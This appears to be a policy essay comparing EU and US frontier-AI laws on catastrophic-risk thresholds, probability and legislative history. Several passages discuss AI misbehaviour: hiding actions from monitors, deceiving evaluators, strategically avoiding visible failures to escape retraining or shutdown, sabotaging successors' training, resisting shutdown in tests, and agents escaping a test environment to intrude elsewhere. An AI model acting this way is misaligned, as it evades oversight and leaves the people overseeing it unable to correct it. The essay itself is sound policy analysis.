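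Several of the Code's testing rules suit this kind of risk. Signatories must examine a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. This matters for misalignment because two models could be equally able to disable a monitoring program while only one was inclined to. Signatories must also include open-ended testing meant to find unexpected behaviour, and the Code requires some outside evaluation. Samwald and colleagues give examples of safeguards, including ways to defend against a model that can subvert its other safeguards.

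### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

For each risk, a signatory builds scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages and damage in euros, and Samwald and colleagues do not prefer numbers to words.

The company then compares the result with tiers it has set in advance. Each tier is a capability threshold that must be measurable and may also take account of propensities or risk estimates. Every risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Code leaves the levels to the company, so the examples here are invented. A company might set its first biological tier at a model that saves a trained virologist some time, and its second at one that can take a chemistry student through every step. For loss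 of control, one tier might be the ability to work unsupervised for a week, and the next the ability to do so while hiding its actions from monitors. Companies must use tiers for the four risks that everyone must assess, but may use other criteria for additional risks.

Companies must also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They forecast when a model will pass the highest tier that any of their models has reached so far. They give the office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail.

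The Code requires a signatory to explain how its criteria keep each risk, and all of them together, at an acceptable level, but it does not define "acceptable". The signatory must leave a safety margin in case tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities, the model improves after testing, or someone gets round the safeguards. Even so, one company could tolerate a 1% chance of a serious loss of control and another only a 0.01% chance for the same model, and neither would break a stated limit.

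A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment, and where necessary restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model. This requirement is stronger than SB 53, which makes large developers follow their own published frameworks but does not require those frameworks to forbid anything. The Code's effect is similar to that of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which would have stopped releases that posed an "unreasonable risk", but companies commit to the Code voluntarily.

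### Signatories and everyone else

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had said in July that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55, which requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, and show the AI Office how it has done so. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code the default and straightforward way of demonstrating compliance. A non-signatory has made no contract-like promise to set tiers or halt a release, but it may do something similar anyway because the Code is the obvious standard for officials to compare it with.

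Signing the Code also does not protect a company from enforcement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so officials need not assume that a company following the Code is obeying the law. The company can still rely on the Code to show compliance if the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding implementing act, so the Code will probably remain voluntary.

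### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for testing, and order providers to reduce risks, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, whereas California's maximum is $1 million.

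The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's December 2026 article *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

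On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU, which matters because the Act applies to models on the market. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

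Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. A later report from the think tank Pour Demain, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office must judge each company's reasoning about what risk is acceptable, and that takes more expertise than checking whether a document exists.

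The omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the definition of systemic risk, the 10^25 presumption or the duties in Article 55. It delayed rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software used in hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The more important change for frontier developers is that the AI Office now has sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own model. One authority can therefore examine both a model and the chatbot its developer sells. For these systems, the office can inspect business premises within the EU, order companies to keep data, and impose daily penalties. The omnibus also promises the office adequate resources but sets no figure.

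### The American test cases under the EU definition

Borderline cases under the American definition come out differently in Europe. If 60 people in 60 towns each use the same model to poison someone, American law excludes the deaths because they arise from 60 incidents. The EU has no single-incident condition, and a model giving identical help to users everywhere is a good example of harm spreading at scale. The difficulty is that the EU also requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, which it probably is not if any chatbot from three years earlier would have given the same advice.

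If an unsupervised model attacked a hospital and seriously injured 51 patients, the attack would meet the American threshold by a margin of one patient. European officials would not need to count the injured, because cyber offence is one of the four risks that signatories must assess. An attack that injured five patients could reveal the same weakness as one that injured 51.

A fall in one company's share price would rarely be a systemic risk, although the Act, unlike the California and New York laws, does not exclude losses of equity. A model that caused panic across European markets might well qualify, since recital 110 includes harm to economic security.

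California's law and the Code differ most when a model copies itself out of its developer's servers without hurting anyone. In California, the legal status of the escape depends on what the copy could do next. The Code requires signatories to assess the possibility of losing control before any escape, whatever the model might do afterwards. A signatory whose model is only good at drafting emails still has to make this assessment, though it can use that fact to argue that the risk is low.

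The EU definition also covers more routes to human extinction. It has no list of qualifying conduct, so a model that contributed to disaster under human supervision, without making a weapon, would count. A slow transfer of decisions to AI systems over twenty years would also count if it foreseeably harmed society as a whole. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves a gap much like the one left by the American exclusion for lawful federal activity.

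### The case for each design

Supporters of an open definition can argue that nobody knows what form an AI disaster will take, so a list of outcomes written in 2025 will miss some of the worst. A casualty threshold would also miss harms that kill or injure nobody, and would catch others too late. A model that deceives its evaluators has injured nobody, and the period before it does may be the only time when people can still correct it. An open definition can also keep giving more weight to more severe harms, while a fixed threshold treats all harms above it the same.

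One argument for a numerical threshold is fair warning. A company facing a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover ought to be able to tell in advance what the law requires, and the terms "significant impact" and "society as a whole" give it little guidance. A fixed threshold also restrains officials. A government that disliked a chatbot's answers to voters could call them a threat to democratic processes, but it could not plausibly claim that they had caused 51 serious injuries. Finally, a narrow definition keeps a small regulator focused on the gravest dangers. The AI Office has 36 evaluators, and work on discriminatory content leaves them less time for pathogens and loss of control.

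The casualty number provides less certainty than it seems to, because it is only one part of the American definition. A developer in California still has to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" and whether human oversight is "meaningful". The EU's flexible approach has a similar weakness, because although officials can object to a company's idea of acceptable risk, they start from tiers and estimates that the company chose, for a model it understands better than they do.

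The EU's design is better for misalignment, mainly because its Code of Practice treats loss of control as a risk in its own right. A legislature could require developers to assess loss of control without a casualty threshold and still keep one for weapons and cyberattacks, where deaths are a reasonable measure of the harm.

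## What a casualty or dollar threshold measures

Engineers and insurers define risk by both how many people an event could kill and how likely the event is. The American frontier AI laws set a threshold of 50 casualties but put no figure on likelihood. The threshold therefore sorts possible disasters by size but does not help decide which dangers deserve the most attention.

### Compute, capability, harm and risk

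People who write about AI regulation use the word "threshold" for four different measurements. A compute threshold measures the number of operations used to train a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using compute thresholds mainly as a first filter, because other factors, such as data quality, also affect what a model can do.

A capability threshold measures what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026, Astra became the company's first model to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety plan. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reached this judgment by testing the model, without waiting for an attack. Under the plan, meeting the threshold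 meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

A harm threshold measures how severe an event is, while a risk threshold also accounts for how likely it is. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest a possible risk threshold under which the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They regard capability as a better guide to risk than training computation, though the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. Developers can count operations precisely and test capabilities fairly well. Direct estimates of risk would be more useful, but risk is the hardest of the three to measure, and estimates for AI were still highly unreliable in 2024.

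### A minimum severity and no probability

The American laws include a harm threshold in the definition of a risk, but they set no minimum probability and no upper limit on the harm.

A casualty threshold can produce odd rankings. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of killing 60 people in a single incident, while another has a 10% chance of killing 45 and injuring nobody else. The expected death toll is 0.6 people a year for the first and 4.5 for the second. Only the first can pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because 45 deaths are below the threshold however likely they are. A third model with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone would have an expected death toll of about 8,200 people a year, but the law puts it in the same category as the first.

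*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) criticises a similar gap in company safety plans that sort models into numbered safety levels but set no upper bound on the highest level. The same precautions may then have to cover everything from a serious accident to human extinction.

### Fifty lives against a billion dollars

American agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base that value on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 drivers would each pay $142 for a device that will save one of them, the value of that "statistical life" is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

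At that value, 50 deaths come to $710 million, and $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths. The two halves of the American threshold are therefore roughly in line, with the property limit about 40% higher. In the original RAISE Act, the death limit was higher, since 100 deaths would come to $1.42 billion and the property limit was also $1 billion.

The gap between the department's valuation of 50 deaths and the $1 billion limit should close over time. The limit is fixed, but the department's figure per death has risen from $9.1 million in 2012 as prices and incomes have grown. If the figure keeps rising at the same pace, it will reach $20 million around 2035, which would value 50 deaths at $1 billion.

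The comparison works less well for serious injuries, because the laws count an injured person the same as a dead one. If a serious injury were valued at a tenth of a death, 51 injuries would come to only $72 million, less than a tenth of the property limit. There is no sign that legislators made these calculations, but the results show that the property limit is not wildly out of proportion to the casualty limit.

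### Eight powers of ten

Human extinction would mean about 8.2 billion deaths, roughly 160 million times the legal threshold of 50 deaths. An event 100 million times the threshold would kill 5 billion people and still leave more than 3 billion alive.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that killed 99% of people and one that killed everyone would be far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations. At today's population, the two wars would have similar death counts, about 8.1 billion and 8.2 billion. If Parfit is right, a death count misses most of what is bad about extinction, though someone who rejects his view can use the count as it stands.

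A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction means as many expected deaths as about 160 incidents a year that each kill 51 people. At the transport department's value per life, the expected loss is about $116 billion a year. Even a yearly chance of one in 164 million means 50 expected deaths a year.

A court might or might not call such a risk "material". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case about a company that had denied holding merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court applied that test under SB 53, there would be a good argument that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is material. A developer could reply that securities law protects investors' decisions and has little to do with public safety, and that a reasonable company would not plan for a danger this improbable.

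Proving the probability of extinction would be harder. There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, and two experts could honestly give estimates that differ a thousandfold. A court might never need to choose between those estimates, because a model that could help cause extinction could usually also help cause smaller disasters, which are more likely and easier to prove.

### Where most of the expected deaths lie

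Researchers often describe the sizes of disasters with a power law, a formula in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate. In this model, if an AI incident kills more than 50 people, the chance that it kills more than *x* people is (50/*x*)^*a*, where *a* controls how quickly large disasters become rare. If *a* is 1, an incident ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. If *a* is 0.5, it is only about three times as rare. The curve has to stop at 8.2 billion, the world's population.

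| Value of *a* | Median deaths per incident | Average deaths per incident | Share of expected deaths from incidents killing 50 to 500 | Share from incidents killing 820 million to 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | About 640,000 | 0.02% | 68% |
| 1 | 100 | About 950 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 71 | 100 | 90% | Almost none |

With *a* at 0.5, half of these incidents kill fewer than 200 people, and only about one in 6,000 kills more than 820 million. Yet those rare incidents account for 68% of expected deaths. A regulator that wanted to save as many lives as possible would spend most of its effort on disasters it had never seen. With *a* at 2, the same regulator should concentrate on incidents not far above the legal threshold.

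The table leaves out the part of the curve above world population. Counting every incident in that part as killing everyone would raise the top band's share from 68% to 84% when *a* is 0.5, and from 12% to 17% when *a* is 1.

A 50-death threshold works equally well as a legal definition in all three cases, but it doesn't help determine which case is closest to the truth. Estimating *a* with any confidence would take dozens of incidents, and AI models have caused few or none of this size. Even a good estimate from incidents that killed hundreds would be of little use for judging the risk of extinction unless it also held for death tolls ten million times larger.

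### Why extinction by misaligned AI may fit no curve

A power law makes the most sense when one process produces both small and large events. Small and large earthquakes both come from rock slipping along faults, so a record of small ones helps geologists estimate how often large ones happen. But a misaligned AI that could defeat every human attempt to stop it might have little in common with a model that crashes a hospital's network.

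If such a system could plan, it would also have an incentive to avoid small disasters while people could still correct it, since a visible failure would lead them to retrain it or switch it off. The pattern of harm might then be many ordinary accidents, no mid-sized disasters, and a separate chance of extinction. People could infer almost nothing about that chance from the ordinary accidents. It could be far higher than the curve implies, or it could be zero.

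The curve may also overstate the risk of the highest death tolls. Killing the last 1% of humanity may be much harder than killing the first 1%, because some people live on remote islands, in submarines or in sparsely populated areas. By the time a virus had killed a tenth of the world's population, survivors would also have protections that the first victims lacked, such as closed borders and isolated households.

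One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a harm that a casualty count would miss: sabotage by heavily relied-upon AI systems that permanently makes a future global catastrophe much more likely. For now, the company has in mind models used inside AI companies, which might manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence people use to judge their safety. Such sabotage would kill no one immediately but would raise the probability of a later disaster, for which the American definitions set no number. Precautions against ordinary mass-casualty events might or might not also prevent it.

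### Fifty deaths beside other lines

Real attacks have passed the American threshold without threatening civilisation. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 or 14 people and seriously injuring roughly 50, which would probably have been just over the threshold. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If an unsupervised frontier model had carried out a theft that large, it would have passed the dollar limit with nobody hurt. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, although some of that was lost business, which the current laws probably do not count.

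AI companies originally set their own thresholds much higher. Anthropic (2023) wrote its first safety policy to address large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

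Anthropic has since dropped the numbers. Its July 2026 policy is about the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a footnote states that this differs from the definition in SB 53. For advanced chemical and biological weapons, the policy's benchmark is a disaster comparable to or worse than COVID-19. The World Health Organization has recorded more than 7 million COVID-19 deaths, about 140,000 times the American casualty threshold.

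Both companies now keep a separate document for complying with the law. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 that covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the legal figures and states that the company's Preparedness Framework may define the most serious risks differently. It gives the casualty figure as "greater than 50 fatalities" and omits serious injuries, so it does not expressly include an attack that injured 51 hospital patients and killed none. The omission may matter little, because OpenAI promises elsewhere in the document to manage catastrophic risks as California defines them.

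OpenAI's higher threshold may change too. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the critical cybersecurity threshold (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Researchers who study global catastrophes use still larger numbers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would be too little to count as a global catastrophe and that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion would be enough, but they left the exact boundary open. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by the Global Challenges Foundation and the Global Priorities Project, set the threshold at the death of about a tenth of the world's population.

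| Where the line comes from | People | Multiple of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 1 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | At least 40 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Somewhere from 10,000 to 10 million killed | 200 to 200,000 |
| Global Challenges Foundation and Global Priorities Project, 2016 | A tenth of humanity killed | 16 million |
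| Extinction | Everyone killed | 160 million |

Under a low legal threshold, a company cannot avoid its duties by arguing that its model would kill only a few hundred people. However, a developer can comply by planning only for disasters close to the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to plan for larger disasters as well, but they can change their own policies more freely than a legislature can change a statute.

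### A federal law that names extinction

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of that year's defence bill, names human extinction but does not regulate AI companies. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of the most serious dangers. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the act's definition of existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The usual academic definition is broader because it does not require everyone to die. The act's other main term, global catastrophic risk, covers events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide.

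Probability was part of the project from the start. The US *Senate Report 117-254* says the bill would set up a committee to determine the full range of such risks and how likely each kind was. The version that a Senate committee approved referred to threats "with varying likelihood", such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. In the first assessment, written for the research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined six hazards, including AI.

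The federal act requires officials to study how likely extinction is, but no AI company has to do anything as a result. The state laws place duties on AI companies without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of extinction. A state regulator could use the federal assessment to decide which company reports to read most closely, although the state laws do not tell it to.

### Frequency and severity in other industries

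Regulators of dangerous industries often limit both how bad an accident could be and how often it could happen. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

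Between two such limits, many regulators require companies to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics think this test is vague and discourages innovation, but it stops a company from relaxing once it is below the upper limit.

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people could die at once. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction gives each person a one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying from it, which is at the upper edge of the British "broadly acceptable" range. Across 8.2 billion people, that amounts to 8,200 expected deaths a year.

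Frequency-severity curves deal with this by using the whole death toll. On an F/N diagram, the horizontal axis shows a number of deaths (N), and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill at least that many people (F). The regulator draws a limit that slopes downward, and a company's estimated curve must stay below it. If the limit allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years, it might allow those with 100 or more only once in 10,000 years. Dutch regulators have used a steeper slope, under which an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare.

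Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed one point on such a curve in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regarded the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency was more than one in 5,000 a year. California later chose almost the same number of people and also required a single incident, but set no frequency. The match may be a coincidence, since legislators never explained their number.

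The British figure was meant for major industrial hazards such as chemical plants, not extinction. If it were extended so that the permitted frequency fell tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the limit for an event that killed 8.2 billion people would be a chance of one in 820 billion a year. A one-in-a-million annual chance would be about 820,000 times that limit. Nobody could show that a powerful AI model met such a standard, because no test or historical record can establish a probability that small.

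### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Somebody first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map how a model could cause harm and work out what level of capability, with what safeguards, would push the risk past that limit. For everyday decisions, the company can test for that level of capability without estimating the risk again.

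Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government allows a model to add at most a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If 20 people try to make such a weapon each year, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most five in a million. If safeguards stop 99% of them from getting any help, the model may raise the chance for the rest by up to five in 10,000. The company would then look for a test that shows when a model gives that much help. If 200 people were trying instead of 20, both of these limits would be ten times as strict, so the result depends heavily on how many people are trying, which intelligence agencies may know only roughly.

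A limit on outcomes lets a regulator compare cyberattacks and pathogens in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one and neglect the other. It also lets companies replace old safeguards as better ones appear. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

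The main objection to a strict limit is that it rewards companies for producing low risk estimates, which outsiders may struggle to disprove. Deciding how many deaths to accept in return for a technology's benefits is also a moral and political choice. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators are the most legitimate people to make it, but encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. Until estimates improve, they would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them.

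Companies have only partly begun to account for the likelihood of harm. In 2024 the same researchers found that developers setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. OpenAI now estimates both severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But its tiers describe abilities, such as avoiding detection while carrying out a long plan, and the company gives no figure for the probability of disaster it would accept.

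A legislature could keep the 50-casualty line and add a maximum probability, as British regulators did for industrial accidents. A company could make a serious attempt to show that it met the limit for cyberattacks, because there are years of data on attackers and losses. For extinction through misalignment, the estimate would rest almost entirely on expert judgment. In that case, requiring companies to publish their estimate and reasoning would probably be more useful than a strict limit, because other experts could then challenge the assumptions.

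## Whether extinction concerns shaped the bills

Fear of human extinction helped produce SB 1047, and the bill's official analysis mentions extinction directly. The link is weaker for the laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted. The legislators who wrote them mostly talk about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, and many of SB 53's supporters had other priorities.

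### The groups behind SB 1047

In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and its "sponsors" are outside groups that propose it or help draft and promote it. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco was the author of SB 1047. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group.

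The Action Fund is the clearest link to extinction concerns, because its parent organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an essay against the bill, Dean Ball accused the center of "drafting it in all but name". He reported that the center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism, a movement in which many people have long worried about AI. Ball also quoted Nathan Calvin, then the center's senior policy counsel, who said the center set up the Action Fund after many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Calvin's account suggests that Wiener was at least as active as the center in seeking contact.

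The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author backed SB 1047, summarised the bill as forcing AI companies to take some steps against "AI-caused existential catastrophes". But the same post says that Economic Security California Action joined because it wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would let academics train AI models without venture capital, and that the sponsors combined the two sets of goals in one bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, in a letter that seemed to be mainly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs.

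The best official evidence is a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). It opens with a letter in which current and former AI company employees warned of "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee repeated the phrase in its own assessment and described the bill as a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. Any legislator who read the first two pages would have known that extinction was one of the reasons for the bill.

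Three advocates of the California bill, Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, told the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. They had a reason to play down extinction, because opponents were using it to discredit the bill. But their answer also fits the bill's text, which covered cyberattacks that caused $500 million in damage, even if nobody died. People can worry about extinction and still want a law that deals with smaller disasters.

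### The sponsors and findings of SB 53

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety did not sponsor it, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) did not include the center in its September list of registered supporters. Calvin, however, had moved to Encode and worked on the new bill there.

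That list has more than 50 entries, including the Existential Risk Observatory, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, which all work on threats to humanity's survival. It also includes the state labour federation, an ironworkers' council, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Anthropic. Some of these groups probably cared most about extinction, while others wanted more control over technology companies or, in Anthropic's case, a common standard for its competitors.

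In its finding on loss of control, reproduced by AGORA, the legislature wrote cautiously that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities" that pose catastrophic risks. It also found that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". On that principle, a developer that considered extinction foreseeable ought to take more care to prevent it than to prevent an accident that kills 60 people. However, findings only explain a law's purpose, and this one doesn't create a separate duty.

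The committee's account of SB 53 cites the extinction statement but lists loss of human control among the "less-established" risks, which scientists still debate. It also cites the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, in which acting early may produce useless rules, while waiting for proof may leave no time to act. Legislators can support precautions on this basis without believing that extinction is likely.

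### New York and Illinois

Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes, divides AI bills into those that address current harms and those that address possible future ones. In *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that most of his colleagues' bills were about current harms. He also said that his constituents worried about jobs, privacy and surveillance, and would probably not rank AI among their top concerns. The RAISE Act therefore seems to have come more from his own interest in the subject and his background in computer science than from voters' demands.

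*Sam Altman is Right*, a joint statement by the two sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and severe financial crimes as the dangers. Bores gave similar answers when members questioned him on the Assembly floor in 2025, adding that some models had resisted being shut down in tests. Daniel Norber asked about a "Terminator 2 scenario", and Jacob Blumencranz asked why a model that brought down a plane with 87 people aboard would fall below the bill's 100-person line. Bores replied that existing law dealt with liability after a crash, and that the bill specified which extreme cases developers should plan for. "We had to draw the line somewhere," he said, without giving a reason for the number.

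Others have connected the RAISE Act to extinction more directly. The listing for *The RAISE Act*, a For Humanity podcast episode with Bores, mentions estimates of up to a 10% chance of extinction. The wording is the show's, so it is poor evidence of what Bores intended.

Illinois's sponsors also avoided the subject of extinction. Senator Mary Edly-Allen described SB 315 as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker spoke of "catastrophic risk, much of which isn't fully understood yet", CBS News reported. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, testified that three leading companies had found their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that his group, Anthropic, the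 state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans recommended amendments.

In September 2026 the three state laws' main authors called on AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. Their letter, which Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, warned that researchers might be unable to stop models from "going rogue", but the danger it described was to digital infrastructure and essential systems. The letter shows that they were concerned about misalignment, but not whether they also feared extinction.

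### The science-fiction objection

Some Silicon Valley leaders dismissed the basis for SB 1047 as "science fiction", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Eight California members of Congress complained more mildly, in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, that it was skewed towards "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". One of them, Representative Zoe Lofgren, argued separately that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy".

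Many opponents cared at least as much about the bill's economic effects. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He predicted that AI start-ups would fail without freely available models to build on, an outcome he called "pretty apocalyptic". Investors accused the bill's drafters of "a fundamental misunderstanding of the technology". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem", and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi sided with her, as Fortune (2024) reported. All of these objections are compatible with believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

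Some of the claims about what the bill required of developers were also wrong. Lovely points out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm, although the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it distinguished from certainty. Wiener amended the shutdown requirement to make clear that it did not apply to open models outside the developer's control.

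The leading researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both supported SB 1047. Three AI experts and a legal scholar argued in a letter that the risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was right that AI agents could evade their developer's control, and the letter's forecast was better than that of some critics, who had dismissed such risks as science fiction. The intrusion is much weaker evidence about whether such a system could kill everyone. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still preferred a federal law.

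By 2025, at least some opponents had changed their argument. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked for amendments to SB 53, partly because its main duties fell on large companies. In their letter, printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they complained that this ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". They also objected to the fines and reporting rules, so the complaint may have been tactical. Still, they would have had little reason to ask for wider coverage if they considered catastrophic risk imaginary.

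### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not mention extinction or call the bill science fiction.

He objected to the bill's design. He thought that a law aimed only at the largest models would overlook smaller ones and might give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large model that answered simple questions would have faced the same strict standards as one that helped run a hospital. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

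The complaint about settings makes sense for harms such as biased hiring, which depend on how an employer uses the software, but it is less convincing for weapons. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of terrorists who adapt a company's model for an attack. They would ignore any rule about how they used it, so a regulator could realistically reach only the company that trained the model.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed the criticism earlier, while he could still have changed the text. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter article, attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbyists. Both groups did press for a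 veto, but nobody has shown that their pressure decided the outcome.

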